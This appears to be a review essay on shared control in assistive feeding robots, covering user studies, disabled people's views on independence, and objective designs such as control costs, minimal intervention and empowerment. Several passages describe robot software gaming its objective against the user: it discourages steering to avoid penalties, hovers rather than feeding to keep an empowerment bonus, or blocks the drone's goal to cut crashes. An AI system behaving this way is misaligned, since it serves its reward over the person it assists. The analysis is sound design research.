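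Users solved 47 of the 71 problems that came up, and researchers had to step in for the other 24. When the robot stopped too far from one man's mouth, for example, he pressed "retry" and it came closer. When it couldn't find a path to a piece of food, users selected the food again. The total somewhat overstates how often users could solve problems, because 22 of the 47 solved problems happened to one man whose phone kept covering the app with other windows. The other users solved 25 of their 46 problems.

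Results varied widely between users. One man solved eight of his nine problems, while one woman solved only two of 12. For her, a sensor lost its connection, software crashed and the fork sat crooked in the gripper. A "retry" button can't fix any of these. More control helps users recover only if one of their options deals with the cause of the failure.

One man had set the robot to continue automatically whenever it detected his face. When he pressed "back" while the robot was at his mouth, the fork moved away, but this setting made it come straight back. The team corrected the problem before the next participant's meal.

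### Five days at home

One of the six, who had an injury at the second vertebra of the neck, then used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. This time he could use all the settings and steer the arm directly. He alternated between days in bed and days in his wheelchair, so the robot, the plate and his head changed position between meals.

He started each meal by checking the arm's saved positions. He adjusted the one above the plate to match where the plate was that day, and tried several resting positions until he found one that kept the arm well clear of his computer. When light reflecting from his forehead interfered with the face detection, he asked a caregiver to put a cap on him.

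In some lighting, the robot still couldn't find his face reliably, and he didn't want it to approach by itself in case the fork came near his eyes. He could steer it to his mouth, but this took many separate movements. He then found and set a resting position from which turning a single joint brought the fork straight to his mouth, so he needed only one button.

He also mixed manual and automatic control when picking up food. Sometimes he moved the arm to a better starting point and let the robot do the rest. At other times, he let the robot position the fork above the food, then paused it and finished the pickup manually. By itself, the robot picked up at least 80% of the bites in only five of the ten meals and brought at least 80% of them to his mouth in six. Without manual control, he would probably have needed someone else's help more often.

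This is good evidence that variable autonomy can help a user get through a meal when the automation fails, but it comes from a single person, who helped design the system and co-wrote the paper. Researchers also set up the robot before each meal and stayed nearby. Another user might not have thought of the one-button solution, or might have asked a caregiver to feed them after the second failure.

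### How much say is enough?

The home user sometimes took over completely, but much less control may be enough for people to accept an automatic system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to choose between making their own forecasts and using an algorithm's, with pay that depended on accuracy. People were considerably more likely to choose the imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. They also forecast more accurately as a result. The researchers conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more control.

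Letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts can help even if the adjustments make each forecast worse. Suppose the algorithm is off by 10 points on average and a person by 16. If she can move each of the algorithm's forecasts by up to 2 points, her average error can't exceed 12. That is still better than if she rejected the algorithm and relied on her own forecasts.

This may help explain why, as Logg and colleagues note, people rely so widely on advice from algorithms. They can ignore the advice or follow only part of it.

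A feeding robot could offer a similarly limited choice, such as letting the user move the fork's stopping point by up to 2 cm. We don't know whether this would satisfy someone who wants to steer. The forecaster can easily change a number and see exactly what she has changed, while a robot's user may have to operate a sip-and-puff switch to adjust a movement that hasn't happened yet. Gopinath and colleagues' uninjured participants already had a say in the help and still reduced it further for the second task, so a small say may not be enough for everyone.

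### Defaults that stick

A user's final setting may depend on where she started. Suppose she is content with any α between 0.3 and 0.7 and stops adjusting as soon as she reaches that range. If the robot starts at 0.5, she leaves it there. If it starts at 0.1, she stops at 0.3, and if it starts at 0.9, she stops at 0.7. A researcher who saw only the final settings might think they came from three people with different preferences.

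All of the participants in Gopinath and colleagues' study began the first task at the middle preset. The team could have tested how much this mattered by starting half of them at the lowest preset and half at the highest. If both groups ended up at similar settings, the choices would reflect what people want. The revisions in the second task show that people don't always stay where they start, but they don't show how much the starting point influenced them.

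The default matters most to users who find the setting hard to change. In Nanavati and colleagues' first study, selecting a bite took a median of 22 seconds for a man who used voice control, 10 seconds for a man who used a mouth joystick and about 6 seconds for those who touched the screen. Voice control works well with labelled buttons, but picking a point on an image with it is slow. A slider would probably also be slow to set by voice, so a few named modes may suit this user better.

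If changing a setting saves 5 seconds per bite, a change that takes 22 seconds saves time overall by the fifth bite, and one that takes 6 seconds does so by the second. Both users would therefore lose time if they changed the help for each bite.

### Too many settings

The home user called the amount of choice he had "the sweet spot" and was glad he didn't have to write code. But when the researchers showed him the robot's model of the surrounding objects and discussed how he might adjust it, he told them to "totally automate that". Nanavati and colleagues nevertheless think users must be able to customise this model, because the robot offered only a few ready-made versions. The home user might accept this if he could point out a new obstacle and leave the geometry to the software.

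Adjusting settings can also take up caregivers' time. The home user expected his caregivers to offer to feed him themselves if setting up and adjusting the robot took too long, and he thought this would be reasonable.

### Can users tell which setting suits them?

Choosing a setting is useful only if people can recognise what it does. *Are Preferences Useful for Better Assistance?* (Canal, Torras and Alenyà, 2021) tested this with 30 able-bodied adults. A fully autonomous robot brought an empty spoon to their mouth, put a shoe on their foot and helped them into a jacket. Before each task, participants chose the robot's speed and how often it should speak. For feeding, they also chose how close it should come, and for dressing, they said how far they could move the foot or arm involved.

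The robot performed each task twice. In two of the three tasks, it followed the participant's choices in one attempt and deliberately different choices in the other. In the third task, it ignored the participant's choices both times. Participants then said which attempt had followed their choices, or that they weren't sure. They were right 72% of the time, while random guessing would have been right about 33% of the time.

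Participants also gave higher pleasantness ratings in tasks where the robot followed their choices once (an average of 4.02 out of 5) than in tasks where it never did (3.27). But the question asked whether the interaction was more pleasant when the robot used their preferences, which makes little sense if it never used them. The difference in ratings therefore doesn't clearly show how much people benefit from choosing.

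People made the most mistakes when the robot had ignored their choices in both attempts. Some noticed little difference between the attempts but still picked one, because they assumed their choices must have had an effect. Users might therefore like a setting partly because they believe it works. To measure this, a study would need to include a setting that has no effect.

Participants also had to choose "slow", "intermediate" or "quick" without seeing these speeds demonstrated. Nanavati and colleagues' app let the user try a movement immediately after changing it, which is how the home user found a resting position that kept the arm away from his computer. This works well for a position, because the user can see at once whether the arm is in the way. A curve for α is harder to judge after one attempt, because the same curve can feel helpful when the robot infers the right goal and obstructive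 when it doesn't.

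## What do disabled people mean by independence?

The man who used a feeding robot at home for five days decided what to eat and when, but he needed other people to get the robot ready. He ate mostly independently if independence means deciding how one's life goes, whoever or whatever does the work, but not if it means doing something without human help.

Studies of assistive robots often mix these two meanings of independence. A user who lets the robot do all the steering has lost some independence under one meaning and none under the other.

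### Doing and deciding

The first meaning has shaped much of the technology. A 1988 United States law defined assistive technology as tools that increase, maintain or improve what a person can do. As Jang, Carrington and Begel explain in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), success came to mean completing tasks without relying on others. Early researchers therefore judged devices mainly by completion rates, errors and how soon people could manage by themselves.

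The second meaning comes from the independent living movement, in which disabled people have campaigned since the mid-20th century for control over their daily lives. Yildiz and Gerling (2026) write in *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* that, for the movement, independence meant having the right to control one's life and receiving the support this requires. They cite Reindal, who found that professionals tend to define independence by self-care activities, while disabled people define it as being in control and making decisions.

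Collopy (1988), in *Autonomy in Long Term Care*, argued that conflicts over autonomy in care can arise because people overlook basic distinctions within the concept, such as the one between making a decision and carrying it out. An article in *Health Care Ethics USA* applies this distinction to frail old people who are fully able to make decisions but lack what Collopy called "executional capacity". A caregiver who misses the distinction may make decisions for someone because their arms are weak.

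The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities supports the second meaning. The principles in Article 3 include respect for people's independence and for their autonomy, which covers the freedom to make their own choices. Article 19 gives disabled people the right to live in the community with the same choices as others, and to have access to the support they need to do so, including personal assistance. The treaty therefore treats help from another person as a means of living independently. People may also need help with the decisions themselves. Mitchell (2013) points out that, under Article 12, states should provide access to such support when people exercise their legal capacity.

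None of these articles explains how a robot should share control with its user, but they give no reason to consider someone less independent because a machine moves their fork.

### What a user can hand over

The two meanings allow four combinations, which a meal can illustrate.

| | The user decides | Someone or something else decides |
|---|---|---|
| **The user does it** | She steers the arm to the food she wants | A caregiver insists that she steer the arm, although she would rather save her energy |
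| **A robot or person does it** | She names a bite, and the robot brings it when she asks | The robot picks the bite and the moment |

A user who tells the robot which bite she wants and lets it do all the moving keeps her independence in the second sense, because she still decides what to eat. The participant in an earlier feeding study who wanted to give one command and leave the rest to the robot was asking for roughly this. A robot that chooses the bite and when to bring it takes that decision away from the user, even if the food is good and arrives safely.

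The caregiver's insistence is also a problem because it forces the user to be self-reliant. Steering takes energy, and an occupational therapist who advised a 2023 study of assisted feeding stressed that people with disabilities often have to make their energy last the whole day. Someone who lets a robot feed her at lunch may be saving energy for something she cares about more.

Deciding and doing differ in much the same way as controlling a robot's goal and controlling its motion, but people may want to decide some details of the motion too. Someone being fed by a robot may have firm views about how the fork approaches her face. She can let the robot control the motion and still be independent if she chose to do so and can take back control.

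### Which decisions people want to keep

For *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (2023), Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues interviewed ten people aged 18 to 58 who relied on caregivers to feed them. A team member who was paralysed from the neck down helped to design the study, led the interviews and co-wrote the paper. The participants watched nine one-minute videos of a feeding robot at a family meal, on a date and at brunch with friends. The robot worked as intended in some videos and made an embarrassing mistake in others.

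In one version, the robot waited until the user stopped speaking and then brought the next bite without a command. Participants were very concerned that they would lose control and that the robot would mistakenly feed them while they were listening to someone else. "By giving the robot the command, you are controlling the robot," one man said. Most also disliked the idea of the robot choosing the food. The most popular way to ask for a bite was to press a button, which nobody else at the table would notice.

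But people differed in what they wanted to control. The disabled co-researcher was happy for the robot to do "a lot of the thinking" as long as he selected the food. He would even let it set the pace, because his caregivers already did. Another man didn't mind which piece of food the robot picked up, as long as he gave the command, but he wanted to choose the size of the bite because he worried about choking.

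The co-researcher's remark about pace also shows that people may accept not having control because they are used to it. Someone whose caregivers have always set the pace loses no control when a robot sets it, but he might still value the choice if he had it.

The ten participants, eight of them men, gave opinions about videos, and the team found them mainly through the co-researcher's contacts. Their opinions are better evidence of which decisions matter to people than of how many users would object to an automatic robot.

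A study in an assisted-living community found similar differences. In *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* (2019), Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues observed a meal with five care recipients and five caregivers, interviewed them and showed them a video of a feeding robot. Two care recipients said they sometimes chose their next bite and sometimes didn't. One thought the user should set the robot's speed. Another felt that caregivers sometimes hurried, and expected a robot to "adjust more to our time".

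The team also surveyed 15 experts, including occupational therapists, who strongly agreed that robots could add to disabled people's independence. The survey statement didn't define independence, so we can't tell whether the experts expected people to need less help or to make more decisions.

### Burden and dignity

Even someone who fully controls what a caregiver does may hate having to ask. One man in the 2023 interviews sometimes put off asking for a bite, or barely ate, because he didn't want to interrupt the conversation. An 18-year-old felt bad about repeatedly reminding his mother to feed him in front of his friends. Another man thought the person feeding him couldn't eat comfortably. Participants hoped a robot would let them and their companions eat at the same time.

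Their wish not to burden others is a reason to value independence in the first sense. One participant expected a robot to make him less dependent on his caregiver and thought he might "feel more independent". Another looked forward to eating at his own pace and controlling what he ate, which he called being "autonomous". Disabled people themselves therefore describe both kinds of independence, and one robot may provide both.

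Human help can also feel undignified, though a robot can cause the same feeling. In the assisted-living study, two care recipients felt embarrassed to ask someone for help with eating, and a third said it made him feel like a child.

*Applying "Designerly Framing" to Understand Assisted Feeding as Social Aesthetic Bodily Experiences*, a 2023 study of assisted meals, describes five people with impaired arms or hands, whom it calls Carl, Eric, Oscar, Heidi and Elin. The first four had used Bestic, a robot arm with a spoon, for three weeks to over a year, and a researcher interviewed them in their homes. Elin, who had never used it, discussed meals with her assistant, a designer and the researcher at a workshop. Bestic's manufacturer suggested the four interviewees and sent a technician along, which may have made them less willing to criticise the robot. They still criticised it, and Heidi,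 who was about 70, said that its spills made her feel "like a two-year-old with food everywhere".

### Appearance in company

Heidi said she would never use the robot in a restaurant. Eric, who was about ten, used it at home but refused to take it to restaurants. He thought he would attract less attention there if his mother fed him.

Several people in the 2023 interviews already disliked how strangers stared at them while they ate, and one woman said she probably wouldn't want a robot that drew more attention to her. Participants also wanted the arm to wait beside them before each bite, so it wouldn't block their view of the people they were eating with. One man who couldn't turn his head needed the food to come from the front, but he still wanted the arm to rest at the side. Many feeding robots wait in front of the user's face, which is awkward when eating with others, though there may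 be good technical reasons for it.

Eric preferred to have his mother's help at restaurants, so he was independent in the second sense when he ate there. A researcher who counted how many meals he ate without human help would record those meals as failures.

### Privacy and who sets the robot up

Carl and Elin both had partners who couldn't feed them because of their own disabilities, so an assistant had to be there at meals. Elin wanted to eat alone with her partner. She said they didn't discuss many things over a meal because "some things are secret". After Carl's first meal with the robot, his wife said it was "much more private".

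Somebody still has to prepare the food, put the robot in place and clean it. The people in the 2023 interviews didn't mind this, and they wanted a robot to work with their caregivers rather than replace them. One was happy for his mother to cut up his steak and the robot to feed him.

This arrangement gives people privacy only if the helper can leave the room. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that users of Obi, a commercial feeding robot, sometimes bite the spoon so hard that it falls off, and their impairments keep them from reattaching it. If that happened at every meal, an assistant would have to stay nearby even though the robot did nearly all the feeding. A spoon that stays attached might give a couple more privacy than a better way to choose the next bite.

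A robot can also create a new kind of dependence. One expert in the assisted-living study worried that a breakdown could leave people stranded. People may also lose some of their personal assistance when they get equipment meant to replace it. A feeding robot could then give its user more control over meals but less control during the rest of the day, because there would be less help available.

### When doing it oneself matters

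Before she became ill, Elin liked to peel shrimps in front of the television. Afterwards, her assistant served them already peeled on a sandwich, and she said it could have been any other sandwich. She still decided what to eat and when, but she missed peeling the shrimps, which a robot that brings her the sandwich can't restore.

Care-home residents, too, want to do things themselves as well as make decisions. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents* reviewed 41 studies. In more than half, residents considered it essential to do things for themselves, have a say and keep as much autonomy as possible. In *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences*, residents wanted to make their own beds as well as decide what they ate. But that study also found accounts of "autonomous reliance", in which people willingly depend on others. These findings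 show only that the wishes to do things and to decide are both common, because the residents weren't choosing between kinds of robot control.

Letting a device perform a movement can also limit what a person can do later. *Depending on Independence* describes a researcher's own daily use of assistive technology. Using a device to move from wheelchair to bed gradually eroded a physical skill that had been hard to learn. Someone in this position may be glad of the device every evening and still regret the loss of skill when the device breaks. Occasional practice could preserve the skill, if the device allows it and the user thinks it is worth the effort.

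### Is independence the wrong ideal?

Some disability scholars object to the ideal of independence itself. They argue that it treats non-disabled people's way of living as the standard, and that nobody is really independent. A person who travels "independently" in a powered wheelchair still relies on paved roads, electricity and repairs.

*Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (Bennett, Brady and Branham, 2018) offers a milder version of this criticism. It proposes interdependence as a complement to the usual focus on independence. Focusing on interdependence draws attention to how people create access together and to disabled people's often overlooked contributions.

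For a feeding robot, this means considering everyone at the table. One woman in the 2023 interviews wanted her robot to let friends taste her food, as she would have done without a disability. Another thought she would feel more like part of the group if people could ask her to pass the salt. Others had no interest in sharing food. A caregiver in the assisted-living study feared that a robot would replace the conversation as well as the work: "When we feed, we talk, we laugh." An engineer who aimed only to reduce human help would count the loss of this contact as progress.

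Critics reply that talk of interdependence can hide important differences. Yildiz and Gerling report that some disabled people fear it will blur the distinction between relying on others, as everyone does, and the dependence that others impose on disabled people. The scholar Akemi Nishida describes real care as "messy", with unequal power and workloads. A relationship can therefore be interdependent and still be unfair. The philosopher Eva Kittay objects that the term can distract from people who depend on care and can give little in return, although their claim to care is just as strong.

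Bennett and colleagues said that independence and interdependence aren't opposites, but researchers often treat them that way. Yildiz and Gerling reviewed 70 accessibility papers that used the idea of interdependence. Of these, 37 didn't clearly define it, and 25 presented it as the opposite of independence or as a way to overcome the limits of independence.

Jang and colleagues, a team of disabled, neurodivergent and allied researchers, propose to ask "Do they get to decide?" instead of "Can they do it?" They want disabled people to have "relational sovereignty", the recognised power to choose between independence and interdependence and to set the terms. In their account, people are dependent when others impose the terms, whether the help comes from a machine or a person. A feeding robot that doesn't let its user choose the next bite would therefore make that user dependent, even if no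 other person were in the room.

This idea comes from 90 papers, which the first author selected from 605 for their rich accounts of disabled people's social experience. The selection excluded purely technical papers, so it can't show how often robotics researchers confuse autonomy with doing things alone. The proposal is mainly a philosophical argument and is close to what the independent living movement already meant by independence. Both views have the same weakness, which is that a caregiver or dining companion has wishes too, so the user can't always set all the terms.

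The criticism is strongest against the idea that people should do everything without help. It is much weaker against independence as the power to decide, because people can have that power and still get help.

### Devices that people stop using

If designers and funders ignore what users want, people may stop using the device. Phillips and Zhao (1993), in *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, surveyed 227 adults with various disabilities and found that they had completely abandoned 29.3% of their devices. They abandoned mobility aids more often than other kinds, and were most likely to abandon a device in the first year or after five years of use.

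Four factors were significantly related to abandonment. People were more likely to give up a device if nobody had considered their opinion when selecting it, if it was easy to obtain, if it worked poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. Changing needs had the strongest association, which is a reason to make robots easy to adjust.

The finding about users' opinions concerns the choice of device, so it doesn't show that people abandon robots that take too much control during use. It is also a correlation, which could have more than one explanation. Ignoring people's opinions may lead to unsuitable devices, which they abandon because the devices work badly. Or people who gave up a device may remember having less say in choosing it than they actually had. Either way, asking users takes little effort and may prevent a poor choice, because they know things about their own meals and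 bodies that a supplier doesn't.

Three of the four people who used Bestic stopped, for practical reasons. The spoon was too stiff for Carl's spastic movements and sometimes got stuck in his mouth. Heidi got tired of the spills. Oscar needed about 40 minutes for a meal that took 20 with human help, which would add an hour a day over three meals. His food got cold, and he felt calmer when his family fed him.

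Bestic had a mode in which users could steer the spoon to the food they wanted. A robot can offer that control over the goal and still be too slow or uncomfortable to keep, as Carl and Oscar found within three weeks. If people can try a robot at home before anyone buys it for them, they can usefully give their opinion by ceasing to use it.

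## Can a robot's objective include the user's wish for control?

When a user stops using a robot, its designers learn too late that they overlooked something she cared about. They could try to include her wish for control in the robot's objective, the quantity its software is designed to minimize or maximize. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but the evidence from people comes mostly from studies with video games and flight simulators.

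### What the clock leaves out

The robot that Javdani and colleagues built for continuous help has an objective that roughly amounts to minimising the time to the target. Every moment that the hand spends far from the target adds the same fixed penalty. Close to the target, the penalty falls linearly to zero, so the robot helps less there and the user can adjust the final position.

Suppose a user needs 12 seconds to steer to a cup and the robot could get there in 10. Under this objective, the robot's movement is 2 seconds better for every user, including one who would gladly spend the extra 2 seconds to steer. If the robot is certain which cup she wants, the comparison stays the same, and the robot has one less reason not to take over.

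Participants in the grasping experiment felt less in control with continuous help than with blending, but they rated the two more similarly on whether each did what they wanted. One participant had learned to work a little faster with continuous help but added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own."

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* divides shared autonomy into three problems: listing the likely goals, inferring which one the user has, and turning that goal into movements. Better solutions to the first two would prevent many wrong guesses, but the user's goal is separate from how much of the movement she wants to make herself. A designer could define "goal" broadly enough to list "the blue cup, steered by me" and "the blue cup, fetched by the robot" as separate goals, but a push towards the blue cup could be evidence for either.

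An objective based on time also leaves out effort, because it treats tedious and easy work the same if they take equally long. Effort can be a reason for more help. In the feeding experiment, blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, while participants switched modes to turn the fork downwards. With continuous help, lining up the fork took 18.5 seconds in all. Javdani and colleagues believe people gave up control more willingly because turning the fork felt much more tedious than moving it.

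### A price for overriding the user

The most direct remedy is to add a cost that grows with the amount of help. Suppose a task takes 20 seconds without help and 10 seconds with full help, and the time falls evenly in between. With a control cost of λα², the robot minimises

total cost = 20 − 10α + λα²

The weight λ (lambda) expresses how much the user minds losing control. Because α is squared, the penalty for lost control is small at first and grows faster as the robot helps more. The total is lowest when the time saved by a bit more help equals the added penalty. This happens when 10 = 2λα, so the best α is 5/λ, up to a maximum of 1.

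| λ | Best α | Time taken | Control cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.25 | 17.5 s | 1.25 s | 18.75 s |
| 10 | 0.5 | 15 s | 2.5 s | 17.5 s |
| 5 | 1 | 10 s | 5 s | 15 s |

In this formula, λ is the extra time, in seconds, that the user would accept to avoid handing over the motion completely. For the same λ, the best amount of help is greater on a harder task. If full help cut the time from 60 seconds to 20, the best α would be 20/λ, and the person with a λ of 20 would want full help instead of an α of 0.25. This fits people's tendency to accept more help when it makes a big difference.

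The penalty can also depend on how far the robot's movement departs from the user's command. In blending, this departure is α times the difference between the user's and the robot's commands. If the penalty is λ times the square of the departure, λ is 20, and full help still saves 10 seconds, the best α is about 0.13 when full-strength commands are 90 degrees apart and 0.93 when they are 30 degrees apart. The robot therefore helps more when its command is closer to the user's.

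Adding such a term doesn't guarantee that the robot yields to the user, however. An earlier version of the objective by Javdani and colleagues penalized the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's. To calculate quickly, their software approximates the rest of the objective as a straight line. The best action is then always the user's command plus a correction that doesn't depend on that command. The version they tested produces the same movements without the penalty, so the penalty would not have made people feel more in control.

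In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021), Tan, Koleczek and colleagues penalize the software by a fixed amount each time it replaces the user's action. They tested this with simulated players of a lunar landing game and *Super Mario Bros.* In the Mario game, the software came close to the best possible score while overriding 21% of the player's actions.

Tan and colleagues admit that choosing the penalty "is not intuitive", because the right value depends on the game and how it awards points. Another version of the software adjusts the penalty until it overrides the user at a chosen rate. If the user accepts being overridden 10% of the time, each override raises the penalty by 0.9 steps and each action left alone lowers it by 0.1. These changes balance when the software overrides one action in ten. In the tests, though, this version intervened often even at the lowest settings,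 so it doesn't suit someone who wants very little help.

A third version allows a fixed number of overrides per game. It did extremely badly with a simulated player that tended to repeat its previous action, because this player took longer and needed more overrides than the limit. A disabled user who needs longer for each task could run out of help in the same way.

All three versions count a slight correction and a complete reversal as one override each. Simulated players can't mind being overridden, so the tests don't show whether fewer overrides would make people more willing to use a robot.

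### Measuring the price for one person

A researcher could estimate λ by letting a user choose between steering the robot and letting it take over completely, while varying the robot's speed. Suppose steering takes her 20 seconds, and she finds the two options equally good when the robot takes 12 seconds. She would then accept 8 extra seconds to keep control, so λ = 8, and the formula gives an α of about 0.63.

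This recommendation depends on the assumption that the penalty grows with the square of α. If the penalty were linear, 8α, full help would save 10 seconds with a penalty of 8, and the best α would be 1. We could use a second choice to find out which form fits her. At α = 0.5, the penalty is 2 seconds if it is squared and 4 if it is linear, so she should accept half help once it takes less than 18 seconds in the first case and less than 16 in the second.

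Inferring λ from her existing setting is quicker but riskier, because she may not have chosen that setting. In the example, a dial at 0.5 implies a λ of 10, even if the dial started there and she never touched it.

Gopinath and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down a user's true cost function, because it may depend on things the robot can't measure, such as fatigue and satisfaction. They point to one earlier design that achieved high user satisfaction by including discomfort in its objective, but its formula doesn't carry over to robot arms. Even a good estimate of λ can go out of date within a day as the user gets tired.

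Users may also learn to manipulate the cost. Suppose the software raises λ whenever the user pushes against the robot. She discovers that a hard push makes it back off, and starts pushing hard even when she only wants it to slow down. The robot then gives her less help in general, which she didn't ask for.

A robot that learns by trial and error could also exploit a penalty for overriding the user's commands. The penalty is zero when she gives no commands, so the robot could reduce it by making steering so unrewarding that she lets go of the joystick. Penalizing α itself would avoid this, but it would also discourage help that she doesn't mind.

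### Correcting as little as possible

A designer can do without a price by setting a minimum standard and letting the robot intervene only to maintain it. The executed command is the user's command plus a correction, and the software

makes the correction as small as possible, provided that expected performance stays above a floor

Suppose the floor is a minimum distance of 5 cm between the robot's hand and a lamp. If the user's path passes 3 cm from the lamp, the software shifts the path by 2 cm but doesn't replace it with a faster one. If her path passes 6 cm away, the software doesn't change it.

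Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, used this method in a lunar landing simulation. Their software used a score that penalised crashing, flying off the screen and using fuel, and had no information about where the pilot wanted to go. Minimising corrections discourages software from avoiding collisions by cancelling every command and keeping the vehicle still, which a minimum score alone would not prevent.

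Sixteen men flew with this assistance and with a placebo that left their commands unchanged, without knowing which was which. They landed successfully about 90% of the time with the assistance, and all said it compared favourably with the placebo. The same software also improved their results at flying to a floating target, a task it had not trained on.

In a harder simulation with a drone, 11 of 16 participants crashed significantly less often with the assistance, but only 7 reached the target significantly more often. The software often overrode their commands in order to steady the drone, and more attempts ran out of time. On average, participants still rated the assistance above the placebo.

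Tests with simulated pilots show that a floor can fail badly. Schaff and Walter trained one version of the drone software with a pilot that often repeated its previous action. This version cut the pilot's crash rate from 23% to less than 1%, but largely by keeping the drone from reaching its destination, and the pilot's success rate fell from 68% to 6%.

The designer decides what the floor protects. In the drone simulation, the score also favoured slow, level flight. The designer of a feeding robot might similarly favour slow movements because they seem safer. A user who wants to eat faster would have to work against a standard she never agreed to.

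How a robot maintains the minimum standard also matters. The care-home residents, for example, preferred a wheelchair that corrected their steering over one that stopped.

Software can also define a mistake by comparing the user's command with the alternatives. Tan and colleagues describe an earlier method that considers only the actions that are good enough and picks the one most similar to the user's. Suppose the user's push scores 6 points, a push slightly to one side scores 8 and the best push scores 10. If an action must score at least 70% of the best, the software picks the push slightly to one side. At 50% it keeps the user's push, and at 90% it picks the best one. The percentage serves the same purpose as the floor, and someone still has to choose it.

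*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) describes a rule under which the software intervenes only if the user's action is worse than its own for every goal she might have. If there is a red cup on the left and a blue one on the right, the software accepts a push in either direction, because each leads toward one of the cups. It may correct a push backwards, which leads away from both. This protects her choice of cup even if the robot can't tell which one she wants. But she may be backing away to get a better view of the table, and the rule would treat this as a mistake.

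Minimal intervention also leaves the user with most of the tedious work. None of the 46 mode switches needed to put the lid on the popcorn jug was dangerous, so a floor that covered only safety would not have eliminated any of them. If the floor also required a certain speed, the software would again have to infer the user's goal, in this case where the lid was supposed to go.

### Keeping the user's options open

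Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, propose to help people reach whatever they want without inferring what it is. Their software tries to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much her actions can affect her situation. If every action has a reliable effect, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes she can bring about. With a logarithm to base 2, the unit is the bit:

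empowerment = log₂(number of outcomes she can reach)

If she can reach a drink, a plate or a phone, her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If a box blocks two of them, one outcome remains and her empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0 bits. Moving the box therefore helps her whichever object she wants.

Empowerment counts only distinct outcomes that the user can reach. In an example by Du and colleagues, a robot gains nothing by opening a door that is too small for the person or a second door to the same place. The general definition measures how much information the user's actions carry about the result. If the robot picks one of the three objects at random whatever she does, her empowerment is zero, although three outcomes are possible.

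The robot's reward combines empowerment with any general aims, such as avoiding collisions:

reward = general reward + c × user's empowerment

Du and colleagues first compared this method with goal inference in a simulation. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the robot could move the blocks but didn't know which square the person wanted to reach. The table gives the success rates in 100 trials and, in brackets, the average number of steps in successful trials.

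| Robot's method | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two possible goals including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, right goal missing from the list | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a possible goal | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |

Goal inference worked best when the robot's list of possible goals was short and correct. When the list was long or wrong, the robot sometimes put a block on the square the person wanted. The person then waited beside it, which gave the robot no further evidence, so the situation never changed. Empowerment avoided this problem but took more steps, because the robot cleared paths the person didn't need. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, so that a robot infers the goal when the evidence is good and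 otherwise keeps the user's options open.

Twenty people then played the lunar landing game with two kinds of assistance, neither of which had the landing site's location. One received a bonus for empowerment. Exact empowerment takes too long to calculate, so the software simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured how spread out their end points were.

Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a significant difference. They rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.175). They also found the lander steadier but less responsive to sideways commands. People may therefore have given up some control over the motion in return for a better chance of landing where they wanted.

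The ratings compare two kinds of assistance, so they don't show whether people preferred empowerment to flying without help. They also come from a game in which steadiness helps almost everyone, and steadiness matters less for a robot arm that stands firmly on a table.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) replaces the simulated continuations with learned predictions. In effect, its software predicts what will happen next both with and without knowledge of the person's latest action. The robot earns a reward when knowing the action makes the actual outcome easier to predict.

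Suppose the hand reaches the blue cup half the time overall, but 80% of the time after the user pushes right. When she pushes right and the hand reaches the blue cup, the reward is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the robot goes to the blue cup whatever she does, the two probabilities are equal and the reward is zero. The software alternates between improving its predictions and improving the robot's behaviour, so nobody has to list the user's goals.

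Rewarding a robot for empowerment can also make it preserve options that the user doesn't want. Suppose the robot holds a fork over three pieces of fruit and gets 1 point for delivering one. While the fork hovers, the user can still have any of the three, which adds 1.58c points to the robot's reward. Once the fork has picked up a piece, only one outcome remains and this part of the reward falls to zero. If c is greater than about 0.63, the robot gets more reward by hovering than by feeding the user.

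Similarly, in the landing game, the software overrode the pilot and kept the lander in the air when c was too high. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001, so this method also requires someone to choose a weight.

The measure also counts every outcome equally, so access to two sauces she dislikes adds as much as access to her medicine and a drink. It measures what she can reach, but not whether she wants to reach for it herself. A tired user may prefer that the robot feed her one piece of fruit rather than put three within her reach.

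### Learning how much help someone wants

Javdani and colleagues found that their participants' preferences varied widely, and therefore concluded that assistance should adapt to each user. A robot could do this by learning λ from the user's choices over several days.

Suppose the software starts with three equally likely values of λ, 5, 10 and 20, and assumes that she picks the option with the lower total cost 80% of the time. It offers the task from the worked example with α at 0.25 or 1, and she picks 0.25. Full help (α = 1) would have had the lower total cost only if λ were 5, so the probability of that value drops to 11% and the other two rise to 44% each. Next it offers 0.25 or 0.5, and she picks 0.5. After these two choices, the probability that λ is 10 has risen from 33% to 67%, although she may need to try each level of help before she can compare them.

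If the robot learned from her corrections, she would not have to make these choices. For example, it could lower α by 0.1 whenever she opposes a movement and raise it by 0.02 whenever she accepts one. If she opposes one movement in six, α stays the same on average. But a person may stop opposing the robot because resisting is tiring or has no effect. After 25 movements without resistance, α would rise from 0.5 to 1, and the software would treat her exhaustion as a wish for full automation.

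The difficulty is that the robot learns from behaviour it has helped to shape. Javdani and colleagues infer the user's goal only from her inputs, but they assume that she ignores the robot's assistance when choosing them. Their participant who let the robot do most of the work didn't ignore its assistance, and Schaff and Walter note that people often adapt to the software that assists them.

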